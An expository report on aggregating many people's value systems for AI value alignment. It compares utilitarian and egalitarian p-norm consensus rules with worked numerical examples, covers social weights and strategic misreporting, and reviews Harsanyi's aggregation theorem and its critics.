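# Choosing between utilitarian and egalitarian consensus in value aggregation

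## Value systems and what it means to merge them

Value system aggregation merges many people's moral judgements and priorities into a single set that can stand for all of them. It belongs to research on AI value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Most of that research has assumed one value system to align with, whether a person's or a society's. For software that serves a whole city or a group of countries, someone has to construct that value system. Two rules for doing so dominate the literature. The utilitarian rule selects the compromise with the smallest total disagreement across everybody. The egalitarian rule selects the compromise that is as close as possible to whoever is furthest from it.

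One everyday example is participatory budgeting, in which a city sets aside money, residents propose projects and vote on them, and an allocation procedure picks the winners. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) reports that 137,622 people, about 6.5% of residents, voted in the 2023 round in Paris. Turnout that low tends to tilt the results towards wealthier citizens, so the paper suggests that allocation software should weigh the values of the whole population alongside the votes. Suppose one proposal would replace stairs with ramps, which only a few residents need, but need badly. Residents who put equal access above thrift will want the ramps and those who put thrift first will want the money spent elsewhere, but the software can produce only one budget.

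### The two parts of a value system

A value system consists of a person's or group's judgements of how much actions promote or demote each value, and their priorities among the values. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) represent both numerically in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*.

The judgements run from -1 to 1, with positive numbers for actions that promote a value and negative numbers for actions that demote it. Doing something and not doing it get separate scores. In an example from Abia Alonso and colleagues, helping at the scene of a traffic accident scores 1 under benevolence and failing to help scores -1. The priorities run from 0 to 1 and compare values in pairs, with 0.5 for indifference. Someone who prefers environmental protection to economic development with a grade of 0.75 clearly favours environmental protection without giving it absolute precedence.

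Both parts are necessary because people who share a value can interpret it differently. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of funerals, where wearing black promotes respect in Western cultures, while Asian cultures favour white. Some people associate security with gun control and others with owning a gun, so two citizens could both rank security first and want opposite laws.

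In their 2022 paper Lera-Leri and colleagues built value systems for 34 countries out of the European Values Study, a large survey. They used two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two actions, adoption by homosexual couples and divorce. Three of the countries came out like this:

| Country | Priority of religiosity over permissiveness | Adoption, under religiosity | Divorce, under religiosity | Adoption, under permissiveness | Divorce, under permissiveness |
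|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Poland | 0.80 | -0.49 | -0.17 | -0.20 | 0.34 |
| Georgia | 0.94 | -0.71 | -0.50 | -0.60 | -0.32 |

Poland judges divorce negatively under one value and positively under the other, so its overall view of divorce depends on which value has priority. Georgia judges divorce negatively under both values and Sweden judges it positively under both, so the two countries would still disagree about divorce if Georgians adopted Sweden's priorities but kept their own judgements.

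The researchers offer these figures as rough stand-ins, for illustration only. The priority given to religiosity is the share of citizens who consider religion important. The judgements "under religiosity" are religious citizens' answers, and those "under permissiveness" are everyone else's. A country with a score of 0.5 might therefore be half devout and half secular, with hardly anybody indifferent. Each row of the table already combines the views of millions of people by simple counting, before any merging rule is applied.

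### Identifying, estimating, merging

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, call the process of obtaining such numbers value inference and divide it into three steps. The first is to identify which values matter in the context. For example, security matters in traffic planning, but tradition probably doesn't. The second is to estimate each person's value system. Liscio and colleagues prefer to do this from what people do and the reasons they give for it, because questionnaires often yield hypothetical answers that don't match real behaviour. The third is to merge the individual value systems into one for the group.

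A public consultation on COVID-19 rules illustrates the steps. The software's estimate of one participant's values, Amber's, differs noticeably from the merged value system. The list of values may lack something she cares about, the software may have misread her behaviour, or the merging may be at fault. If the merging is at fault, one proposed remedy is to switch that step from its utilitarian setting to its egalitarian one. Under the proposal, the people affected should take part in any such adjustment, and software should not make it on its own.

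This report concerns the third step, but errors in the first two carry over into it and affect some rules more than others. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single misreported value system can significantly shift an egalitarian merger.

### Distance and consensus

Merging value systems requires measuring the distance between a candidate and the value system of each stakeholder, meaning each person, organisation or country whose values are being merged. The distance is zero when the two value systems are identical. The usual method compares them entry by entry. For instance, Poland's priority of 0.80 lies 0.30 away from a proposed 0.50. Lera-Leri and colleagues apply this method twice, first to merge the judgements and then to merge the priorities.

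The consensus value system is the single value system chosen to represent the whole group. These methods choose the candidate whose combined distance to the members' value systems is smallest, and the utilitarian and egalitarian rules differ in how they combine the distances. The word "consensus" is slightly misleading, since the members need not have agreed to anything.

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four friends decide whether to travel by private car or to share one. Among other things, they rate the safety of the private car on a scale from 1 to 7, and their ratings are 7, 3, 3 and 1. If the consensus is 3, their distances from it are 4, 0, 0 and 2. The total is 6, the smallest possible, so the sum rule selects 3. But the first friend is 4 points away. If the consensus is 4, the distances are 3, 1, 1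 and 3. The total rises to 8, while the largest distance falls to 3, the smallest possible, so the worst-off rule selects 4.

So far each friend has counted the same, but anyone merging value systems also has to decide how much influence each stakeholder gets. A social weight is a multiplier that gives one stakeholder more influence than another, for example by population, and the choice of weights can matter as much as the rule. When Lera-Leri and colleagues merged the 34 countries by the sum rule with equal weights, religiosity came out just ahead of permissiveness, at 0.504. When they weighted the countries by population, religiosity fell to 0.444, behind permissiveness, because Germany, France and Britain are populous and lean towards permissiveness.

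One objection to merging value systems is that the consensus may match nobody's views. In the example above, the worst-off rule chose a rating that none of the four friends holds. The result can be worse when judgements are sharply opposed. If one person scores an action at 1 and another at -1, a merged score of 0 describes neither view. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues respond by giving up the single consensus. In their method, stakeholders state how far they are willing to concede, and software sorts them into groups that each have their own consensus. On two real data sets, this left individuals substantially better satisfied than the existing single-consensus method did. The approach works well where different groups can live under different arrangements, but it helps less with a city budget or a public health regulation, where one decision binds everybody and whoever makes it still faces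 the differences between groups.

### Norms

Many of the decisions that bind everybody take the form of norms, which are rules that permit, forbid or require an action in a group of people or software agents. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes values as motivating people from within, whereas norms work from outside through mutual expectations. An organisation usually sets out these expectations in legislation, contracts or guidelines, and people may depart from them if they can justify doing so.

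Norms change what people do, and people's actions promote or demote values. A norm may forbid an action that promotes something a group member values, or require one that violates it, as compulsory vaccination does for a person with religious objections. A norm is aligned with a value system if its effects promote the values in that system, so the same norm can be aligned for one person and misaligned for another. Ajmeri and colleagues judge a group's norms against its members' aggregated values, so a different merging rule can change which norms count as aligned, and how strongly.

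Some researchers use "value alignment" to mean precisely this relation between norms and values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 172 papers, found that others use the term more loosely or don't define it. The survey's own definition includes balancing the conflicting ethical and political demands that arise from different groups' values.

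### A moral choice inside the arithmetic

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) gives the standard reason for merging value systems instead of finding the correct values and building those in, which he takes from John Rawls. People hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value, and evidence and argument are unlikely to bring them all to one view, even a true one. Designing AI around a single moral doctrine would impose it on everyone who rejects it. Gabriel sees the task as finding a fair way to choose principles, and adding up individual views is one of the candidates he considers.

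Merging starts from the values people actually have, but it doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone still has to choose the rule for combining them. The sum rule and the worst-off rule can give different answers from the same inputs, as they did for the four friends, and the inputs don't determine which answer to use. The choice of rule determines whose disagreement counts most. It needs its own justification, and people who disagree about values may well disagree about that too.

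The utilitarian and egalitarian rules are two settings of one number, the exponent p. The method raises stakeholders' distances from the consensus to the power p before adding them, so a larger p gives more influence to those far from it. Setting p = 1 gives the utilitarian, or sum, rule, and p = infinity gives the egalitarian, or worst-off, rule. Because the rules differ only in p, there is some reason for caution about relying on the two long traditions of moral argument that their names call up.

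In *The design of socially optimal decisions in a consensus scenario*, González-Pachón and Romero (2011) described the conflict as one between a "majority principle" and a "minority principle", and used a forestry problem as the test case. Five years later, in *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles*, González-Pachón and Romero (2016) invoked moral philosophers by name and derived what they called three basic universal ethical principles as special cases of minimising one distance function. In 2022, Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the scheme to AI value alignment and called p itself the "ethical principle", with a footnote warning readers not to confuse it with the values being aggregated. They kept that usage in 2024.

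Other papers give p = 1 different names. In *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making* (Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2024), it stands for maximum freedom. In *Implications of Parameter Selection in Dynamic Multiobjective Models in Economics and Finance* (Salas-Molina, Pla-Santamaria and colleagues, 2022), it stands for maximum efficiency, and p = 2 for balance. The same arithmetic has thus been named after four different ideals: majority rule, freedom, efficiency and utility. Salas-Molina and colleagues are right that anyone who sets p implicitly selects a principle, but which principle depends on what the distances measure.

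The distances here measure disagreement, so the terms "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" fit only loosely. Utilitarians add up happiness, whereas the sum rule adds up gaps between value systems. The egalitarian label has a similar problem. In an example from Salas-Molina and colleagues, a town must choose between a parking lot and a bike lane. The parking lot wins under p = 1 because most people drive, and the bike lane wins under p = infinity because the cyclists are the "worst-off group". But the example shows only that drivers outnumber cyclists, not that cyclists are badly off. Under the worst-off rule, a rich and contented resident with very unusual opinions would count as the worst-off person in town.

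The Marxian principle, which has dropped out of the AI literature, defined equity as placing every stakeholder at the same weighted distance from the consensus. This is always possible with two stakeholders but usually impossible with more. Among the four friends, the only rating equally far from 7 and 3 is 5, and the only one equally far from 3 and 1 is 2, so no rating is equally far from all four. Lera-Leri and colleagues set the principle aside in both 2022 and 2024 because it often imposes so many constraints that no solution exists.

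That reason is computational, not moral. Salas-Molina and colleagues describe an approximate version that minimizes the differences between people's distances from the consensus. For the four friends, it gives a consensus of 5, with distances of 2, 2, 2 and 4. The total distance is 10 and the largest is 4, both higher than with a consensus of 4. Three of the friends are equally far from the result, but two of those three would be closer to a consensus of 4.

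## What the sum rule and the worst-off rule compute

Suppose five stakeholders must settle how much priority value A gets over value B. They grade it from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for indifference, and their grades are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Four prefer B, and the fifth strongly prefers A. The sum rule produces a consensus of 0.3, which ranks B above A, while the worst-off rule produces 0.55, which ranks A above B.

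### The formula

Let $x_i$ be the grade of stakeholder i, $w_i$ that stakeholder's social weight, and $c$ a candidate for the consensus. The combined distance between the stakeholders and the candidate is

$$U_p(c) = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, |x_i - c|^p \right)^{1/p}$$

and the consensus is whichever c makes this number smallest. The vertical bars remove the sign of each gap, so a consensus 0.1 too high for someone counts the same as one 0.1 too low. To merge whole value systems, Lera-Leri and colleagues also add up the gaps over all the entries. Because the entries are simply added together, each one ends up with the same consensus as it would on its own, at least while p is finite.

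Raising the exponent p increases the largest gap's share of the sum. If everyone has equal weight and the candidate is 0.3, the gaps are 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.6. At p = 1 they add up to 0.8, and the fifth stakeholder accounts for 75% of that. Squaring the gaps raises the fifth stakeholder's share to 95%, and taking the fourth power raises it to 99.8%. At a high enough power, the sum consists almost entirely of the largest gap, so the only way to reduce it is to move the consensus towards the outlier until somebody on the other side is just as far away.

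The root outside the brackets doesn't affect which candidate wins. It only converts the result back to the original units. As p grows without limit, the whole expression approaches the largest gap:

$$U_\infty(c) = \max_i |x_i - c|$$

The sum rule and the worst-off rule existed before they were called utilitarian and egalitarian. González-Pachón and Romero (1999), in *Distance-based consensus methods*, proposed one model that minimises the weighted total of disagreement, another that minimises the maximum disagreement, and a third that contains both as special cases.

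### Median, mean and midpoint

For the five stakeholders, with equal weights, the formula gives these results:

| p | Consensus | Total distance | Largest distance | Value ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | B |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.48 | B |
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.17 | 0.41 | B |
| 4 | 0.52 | 1.26 | 0.38 | A |
| infinity | 0.55 | 1.35 | 0.35 | A |

Computers find the consensus by linear programming at p = 1 and p = infinity, by a direct formula at p = 2, and by repeated approximation for all other values of p.

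At p = 1 the consensus is the median, the middle grade when the grades are listed in order. Moving it from 0.30 to 0.31 brings it 0.01 closer to the stakeholders at 0.4 and 0.9 but 0.01 further from each of the other three, so the total distance rises by 0.01. Moving it down to 0.29 helps one stakeholder and hurts four. Only the number of stakeholders on each side matters, so it makes no difference that the fifth stakeholder is 0.6 away and the fourth only 0.1.

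With an even number of stakeholders there are two middle grades, and any point between them has the same total distance, as Linares and Romero noted in *Aggregation of preferences in an environmental economics context* (2002). This affects the European result in the previous section, where religiosity came out just ahead of permissiveness at 0.504. The middle two of the 34 countries are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51, so a consensus of 0.49 fits the data as well as the 0.504 that Lera-Leri and colleagues reported, but it puts permissiveness ahead. With equal weights, the sum rule doesn't determine which of the two values ranks first in Europe.

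At p = 2 the consensus is the mean. Because the gaps are squared, a small move of the consensus changes each stakeholder's term in proportion to their gap, so the best point is where the gaps above and below have equal totals. At 0.42, the fifth stakeholder is 0.48 above the consensus, and the other four are 0.22, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.02 below it, which also adds up to 0.48. Lera-Leri and colleagues proved that the consensus is the mean for every entry of a value system, or the weighted mean when social weights are unequal.

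At p = infinity, the consensus is the midpoint between the two extreme grades. The stakeholders at 0.2 and 0.9 are both 0.35 away from 0.55, and moving the consensus in either direction would put one of them further away, increasing the largest distance. The other three grades could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9 without changing the consensus. In the European data, the extremes are the Czech Republic at 0.22 and Georgia at 0.94. Their midpoint is 0.58, the figure Lera-Leri and colleagues obtained from all 34 countries.

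The consensus moves most at low values of p. In the example, the mean is already almost halfway from the median to the midpoint. For the European data, Lera-Leri and colleagues located the halfway point between p = 2 and p = 3, and by p = 6 or 7 the results were practically the same as at infinity. Salas-Molina and colleagues found a similar pattern in the forestry case, where seven people who use a Swedish forest for recreation compared five criteria in pairs. The largest gap between any answer and the consensus was 6 at p = 1, 4.57 at p = 2 and 4 at infinity, and little changed beyond p = 3.

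The ranking of the values can flip as p increases. In the example, the consensus crosses 0.5 at about p = 3.2, where A overtakes B. Lera-Leri and colleagues found the same kind of flip for Europe when they weighted the countries by population. The priority of religiosity rose from 0.444 at p = 1 to 0.495 at p = 2 and 0.521 at p = 3, which moved it ahead of permissiveness.

Intermediate exponents are therefore less safe than they may look. At p = 4, the consensus already ranks A first, against the view of four of the five stakeholders. Yet in a table of guidelines, Abia Alonso and colleagues list the risk of bias as "ignores minorities" for p = 1, "ignores majority" for p = infinity and "no risk" for everything between.

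If the fifth stakeholder moves from 0.9 to 1.0, the median stays at 0.30, the mean rises from 0.42 to 0.44, and the midpoint rises from 0.55 to 0.60. The mean moves by a fifth of the change because there are five stakeholders. With five hundred, it would move by a five-hundredth of the change, while the midpoint would still move by half. A larger population therefore reduces the effect of an extreme view under the mean, but not under the worst-off rule.

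### Worst entry or worst person

When each stakeholder has a single grade, it is clear who is worst off. A value system has many entries, though, and the literature uses "worst-off" in two senses.

In Lera-Leri and colleagues' formula, p = infinity minimises the largest gap on any single entry of anybody's value system. The formula never adds up a member's gaps, although they describe it as minimising the disagreement of the most displaced member of society. Abia Alonso and colleagues compute each person's overall distance from the consensus before raising it to the power p, so their version minimises the distance of the worst-off person. Linares and Romero also limit each group's total disagreement. In Salas-Molina and colleagues' paper, the formula for the Rawlsian case takes the largest single gap, but the optimisation programme for solving it, which comes from González-Pachón and Romero,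 caps each individual's total.

The two versions can give different consensus scores for every project. Suppose three residents judge a library, a park and a bus lane. Each gives a score of 1 to a different project and 0 to the other two. Every project then has the scores 1, 0 and 0, so minimising the largest single gap gives a consensus of 0.5 for all three. Each resident then has three gaps of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. Minimising the largest personal total gives a consensus of 0 for all three projects, which leaves each resident with a single gap of 1. Measured by total distance, the worst-entry version therefore leaves every resident worse off than the other version does.

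At p = 1, the worst-entry and worst-person versions give the same result if a person's distance is the sum of their gaps, because the order of addition doesn't change the total. The sum rule also gives 0 for all three projects here. The two versions can still diverge as p rises.

The worst-person version fits the moral argument better, because only people, not entries in a table, can be badly off. But it relies on a personal total, which can't reflect that someone might mind one complete defeat more than three half-defeats. The total also depends on how the researchers drew up the list of actions. If they include three nearly identical questions about divorce, disagreement over divorce counts three times.

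When applied to Europe, the worst-entry version also has no single "worst-off" country. Azerbaijan (-0.85) and Iceland (0.70) set the largest gap for the judgements, on adoption by homosexual couples judged under permissiveness, while Georgia and the Czech Republic set it for the priorities. The consensus on other judgements can vary a good deal without affecting the largest gap. For divorce under permissiveness, Lera-Leri and colleagues reported a consensus of 0.234 in 2022 and 0.159 in 2024 for the same 34 countries. Both are optimal, and leximin is meant to break this kind of tie.

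A personal total can also reflect how much each person cares about an entry. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues divide each gap by one minus the priority that the person gives to the value, and square the result. Without this scaling, the worst-off rule gave the four friends a consensus safety rating of 4, halfway between the highest and lowest ratings. The friend who rated the private car 1 gives safety a priority of 0.4, and the friend who rated it 7 gives it 0.2. With the scaling, a consensus of 4 leaves the friend at 1 worse off than the friend at 7, and the worst-off rule would give about 3.6.

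### Where the social weight stands

The literature also disagrees about social weights, and here the difference is a single symbol. Lera-Leri and colleagues multiply the weight by the gap after raising the gap to the power p, as in the formula above. Salas-Molina and colleagues raise the weight to the power p as well:

$$U_p(c) = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^{\,p} \, |x_i - c|^p \right)^{1/p}$$

They define U with a minus sign in front and maximise it, which is equivalent. The 2023 journal version of the paper, by Salas-Molina and colleagues, has the same formula. The two teams' formulas behave differently, which is easy to miss because both teams cite González-Pachón and Romero as the origin and share several members.

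Suppose the stakeholder at 0.2 gets a weight of 3 and everybody else keeps a weight of 1. The results are:

| p | Weight outside the power | Weight raised to the power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| infinity | 0.55 | 0.38 |

When the weight is outside the power, the final root shrinks it. A weight of 3 multiplies the stakeholder's gap by 3 at p = 1, by 1.73 at p = 2 and by 1.12 at p = 10. At p = ∞ the multiplier is 1, so the weight has no effect and the consensus is again the unweighted midpoint. When the weight is inside the power, the root cancels the power, so the multiplier is 3 at every p. The worst-off rule then minimises the largest *weighted* gap, which puts B back in first place in the example.

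In the European results, weighting the countries by population moved the consensus at p = 1, but at p = infinity the priority of religiosity was 0.580 with or without the weights. A government that used the worst-off rule therefore couldn't also use population weights to give larger countries more say.

Each placement suits a different meaning of "weight". A weight of 3 outside the power has the same effect as three identical stakeholders with a weight of 1 each, which is correct if the weight is a headcount. It is also correct that a headcount has no effect in the limit as p goes to infinity, because three people who are all 0.35 from the consensus are no further from it than one person is. A weight of 3 inside the power makes each unit of distance count three times as much for that stakeholder. This makes sense if the decision affects them more deeply, as with ramps for residents who can't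 use stairs. It makes less sense for population, because at p = 2 a country with three times the people would get nine times the weight in the average.

### Majority blocs and lone outliers

The characteristic failure of the sum rule is that a majority that agrees can settle the result alone. If three of five stakeholders grade the priority at 0.3, the median is 0.3, and the consensus stays there even if the other two both move to 1.0.

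Linares and Romero came close to this in a planning exercise for Spanish electricity. Four groups divided their priorities among cost, three kinds of emissions and radioactive waste. Regulators, academics and electric utilities gave cost between 0.69 and 0.79 and radioactive waste between 0.02 and 0.17, while environmentalists gave cost 0.13 and radioactive waste 0.71. The sum rule produced 0.69 for cost and 0.17 for waste, almost exactly the academics' position. The environmentalists' disagreement with this result was 1.13 units, or 69% of the total of 1.63. Linares and Romero warned that the sum rule can leave a minority's interests "very badly treated", enough to make the result socially unacceptable.

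Applied to the same priorities, the worst-off rule would choose a compromise halfway between the two groups furthest apart, the environmentalists and the regulators. This compromise gives cost 0.44 and waste 0.37, and leaves no group more than 0.72 away, which is the smallest maximum possible. The other three groups all end up further from the consensus than under the sum rule. The academics' distance, for example, rises from 0.01 to 0.51.

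The worst-off rule fails in the opposite way, because a single extreme stakeholder can change the result. Without Georgia, the highest priority for religiosity in Europe would be Montenegro's 0.87, and the midpoint would fall from 0.58 to about 0.55. Germany, France and Britain could all double their grades without changing the midpoint. Linares and Romero also object that one outlying group can by itself determine the solution.

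This also gives stakeholders a reason to exaggerate. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (Feigenbaum, Sethuraman and Ye, 2013) studies where to build a facility on a line when people report their own locations and want it close to them. Its cost function is the p-distance with equal weights, so the problem is the same as merging a single grade. With two people at 0 and 1, the best location is 0.5 for any p above 1. But if the person at 0 claims to be at -1, the planner will build at 0, where that person wants it.

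A scale with fixed ends limits this kind of exaggeration but doesn't prevent it. If the fifth stakeholder in the running example holds 0.9 but reports 1.0, the midpoint moves to 0.60, and that stakeholder's true distance falls from 0.35 to 0.30. The stakeholder at 0.2 can respond by reporting 0, which brings the midpoint to 0.50. Once there is a report at each end of the scale, the worst-off rule returns the centre of the scale, whatever grades the others give.

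The median gives nobody a reason to lie. A stakeholder who reports a more extreme grade on their own side of the median doesn't move it, and one who reports a grade on the other side can only move it further from what they want. But the median can leave the furthest stakeholder further from the consensus than necessary. Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that the median's p-distance is never more than $2^{1-1/p}$ times the smallest possible, which is about 1.41 times at p = 2 and twice at p = infinity. They also proved that no rule can guarantee a lower ratio without using chance or giving someone a reason to lie. For the five stakeholders, the largest distance from the median is 0.60, which is 1.7 times the smallest possible, 0.35.

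*Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under $L_p$-norm Social Cost* (2026) extends the result to locations on a plane, which corresponds to merging two entries at once. Taking the median of each entry separately still gives nobody a reason to misreport, and the same bound holds for every p of 2 or more when each person's distance is measured in a straight line. So a city that doubts its residents' reports could use the median even if it would rather minimise the largest distance. The largest distance would then be at most twice the smallest achievable.

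## The case for the sum: Harsanyi's two arguments

Utilitarians recommended adding up people's welfare long before anyone gave a good argument for adding. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to "sum up the numbers" for everyone an action affects. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves finds that Bentham did not try to justify summing in particular, and that John Stuart Mill hardly did either. The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for it in the 1950s, one about impartial choice and one about rational decisions under risk. Both concern welfare, so getting from Harsanyi's conclusion to a rule that adds up distances takes a further step.

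### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, starts from the idea that moral judgements are impartial. He models this with an observer who chooses between social arrangements while having an equal chance of being any member of society. In the later, fuller version of the argument, the observer would take on that person's tastes as well as their social position, and so would judge a vegetarian's dinner as a vegetarian does.

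The observer's choice is a gamble, so Harsanyi applies expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational gambling. It assigns each outcome a number, its utility. A rational person multiplies each utility by its probability, adds up the results to get the gamble's expected utility, and picks the gamble where this is highest. If there are three people, the observer has a one-in-three chance of being each of them, so the expected utility is the average of their utilities. An arrangement that gives them 9, 6 and 0 has an average of 5 and beats one that gives everybody 4. For a fixed population, the arrangement with the highest average also has the highest total, so the observer chooses as a utilitarian would. John Rawls later used a similar device to reach a principle that favours the worst-off, but he didn't let the choosers use probabilities, and Harsanyi attacked him for that.

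The utilities also come from gambles. Suppose someone likes bananas most, strawberries less and coconuts least. Set the utility of a banana at 1 and that of a coconut at 0. If the person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, the utility of a strawberry is 0.7. Economists call these numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

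The method works only if the person's preferences meet four conditions. The person can compare any two options, and their preferences never form a cycle. If they rank one option between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good to them as the middle option. The last condition, independence, is that mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two gambles never changes which one the person prefers.

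### Three premises and a weighted sum

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) went over the observer argument again and added a second result, now called the aggregation theorem, as Mongin and Pivato (2016) recount in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*. The theorem involves no imaginary observer and nobody's ignorance of who they are. In Greaves's version it has three premises:

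1. For each individual, the ranking of gambles from better to worse for that individual satisfies expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of gambles from better to worse overall satisfies it too.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall. This is the Pareto condition.

It follows that the overall value of an outcome x is a weighted sum of its utilities for the individuals:

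$$W(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \, u_i(x)$$

where every weight $a_i$ is positive. Mongin (1994) states the theorem with a weaker third premise, which requires only that two gambles are equally good overall whenever they are equally good for everyone. The sum survives this change, but some of the weights may then be zero or negative.

None of the premises involves addition. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows where it comes from with an example. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. With illustrative numbers, an apple has a utility of 0.6 for Ann, and a strawberry 0.8 for Bob. How good is it overall to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, if giving them a banana each counts as 1 and a coconut each as 0?

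Suppose two gambles each depend on the toss of a fair coin. In the first, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob of a strawberry. The gambles are therefore equally good for each person, so by the Pareto condition they are equally good overall.

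By the second premise, the overall value of a gamble is the average of the values of its two possible outcomes. The first gamble is worth half the value of "apple and strawberry", since two coconuts count as 0. The second is worth half the value of "apple and coconut" plus half the value of "coconut and strawberry". If the gambles are equal in value, the value of "apple and strawberry" must be the sum of the other two values.

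If Bob has a coconut in every case, the overall ranking must follow Ann's, so "apple and coconut" is worth 0.6 times as much as "banana and coconut". By the same reasoning, "coconut and strawberry" is worth 0.8 times as much as "coconut and banana". If a banana for one person and a coconut for the other is worth 0.5, whoever gets the banana, then "apple and coconut" is worth 0.3 and "coconut and strawberry" is worth 0.4, so the answer is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

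### The missing weights

The two values of 0.5 were an extra assumption. If a banana for Ann counted as 0.75 and a banana for Bob as 0.25, all three premises would still hold and the answer would be 0.65. As the essay *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* explains, the premises give everyone a vote, but some votes may count for more than others.

Equal weights require an additional principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. To apply it, we have to know when Ann and Bob are at the same level, and we can't learn that from their gambles. We can infer from Ann's choices how she compares an apple with a banana, but not whether a banana benefits her as much as it benefits Bob, because the 1 at the top of each person's scale is only a convention.

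Harsanyi replied that a rational person has to act as if they had assigned probabilities to events, even with little evidence. Likewise, someone who accepts the premises has to act as if they had compared people's welfare, even if there is no objective way to do it. This seems right, but it doesn't help anyone decide which comparison to make.

The same gap appears when engineers merge several people's goals for an AI system. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, consider adding up reward functions, which give a numerical score to each action in each situation. Doubling one person's scores doesn't change that person's favourite course of action, so we can't tell from their behaviour which version is correct. But it can change which course of action is best for the group. Alamdari and colleagues conclude that methods unaffected by such rescaling are much safer, and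 they base their own on rankings.

### Utility and welfare

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised the best-known objection to Harsanyi's conclusion. They accept that the theorem yields a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but these utilities represent choices under risk, and utilitarians want to add up welfare. For each person, the two scales rank outcomes in the same order but may space them differently.

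For example, suppose utility is the square root of welfare. One policy gives two people 5 units of welfare each, and another gives one of them 10 and the other nothing. Total welfare is 10 either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Total utility is about 4.5 under the equal policy and 3.2 under the unequal one, so someone who follows Harsanyi's formula would choose the equal policy, which in effect gives priority to the worse off. The theorem therefore establishes that something has to be added up, but not that it is welfare.

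Harsanyi never really answered this. If society maximises a sum of people's utilities, he wrote, refusing to call those utilities "welfare" is a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves agrees that he missed Sen's point but thinks he was right not to be troubled by it. In her view, the word "welfare" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one. Everyone can tell which of two cubic packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. If "twice the gain in welfare" was vague in the same way, Harsanyi was free to make it precise using gambles. On that definition, the theorem does support utilitarianism, at least in a weighted form.

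Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider a more direct repair, arguing that a gamble is better for someone exactly when its expected welfare is higher. This would make utility and welfare match. It would also mean that a person with a moderately good life would be no worse off staking all of it on a coin toss that either doubles their welfare or wipes it out, which is hard to believe. As some indirect support, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk argue that impartiality and the theorem's premises together imply that the same attitude to risk is correct for everybody, and that risk neutrality seems the natural candidate because it is symmetrical. But the shared attitude could just as well be a cautious one.

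### Fair chances and equal outcomes

Other critics reject the premises. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the second, that the overall ranking must satisfy expected utility theory. Suppose two patients, Ann and Bob, equally need a single dose of medicine, and giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob. Under expected utility theory, tossing a coin for it is then as good as handing it to Ann. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

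Defenders of Harsanyi can reply that the description of the outcomes omits the difference between losing a fair toss and never having been considered. If never having been considered is worse for Bob, his utility is lower in that case, and the formula already ranks the coin toss higher. This reply works, but it requires the utilities to reflect how the decision came about as well as who got what. If people may redescribe the outcomes whenever they dislike the formula's result, the formula rules out very little.

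A related objection is to the Pareto condition, which the fruit example used to derive the addition. With the first coin, Ann and Bob either both get something they like or both get coconuts. With the second, one of them always does better than the other. Greaves notes that anyone who values equality of welfare in itself has a principled reason to reject the condition for gambles. Such a person could prefer the first coin. But before the toss, neither Ann nor Bob has any reason to prefer it, since each has the same chances with either coin.

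Diamond's objection has a counterpart in value aggregation, where software could draw one stakeholder's value system at random. For the five stakeholders of the previous section, with grades of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the sum rule gives a total distance of 0.80. A random draw would raise the expected total to 1.20, but it would give the stakeholder at 0.9 a one-in-five chance of a perfect match and lower that person's expected distance from 0.60 to 0.48. Someone who only wants to minimise the expected total never has a reason to prefer a draw, because a draw can't have a lower expected total than the best single consensus.

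Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, deny that rational agents have to satisfy expected utility theory. People may hold values that they can't measure against each other, so they may fail the first condition, that a person can compare any two options. This matters particularly for value systems. A resident may be unable to say how much thrift would make up for a loss of equal access, but an aggregation method that requires a number will still use one.

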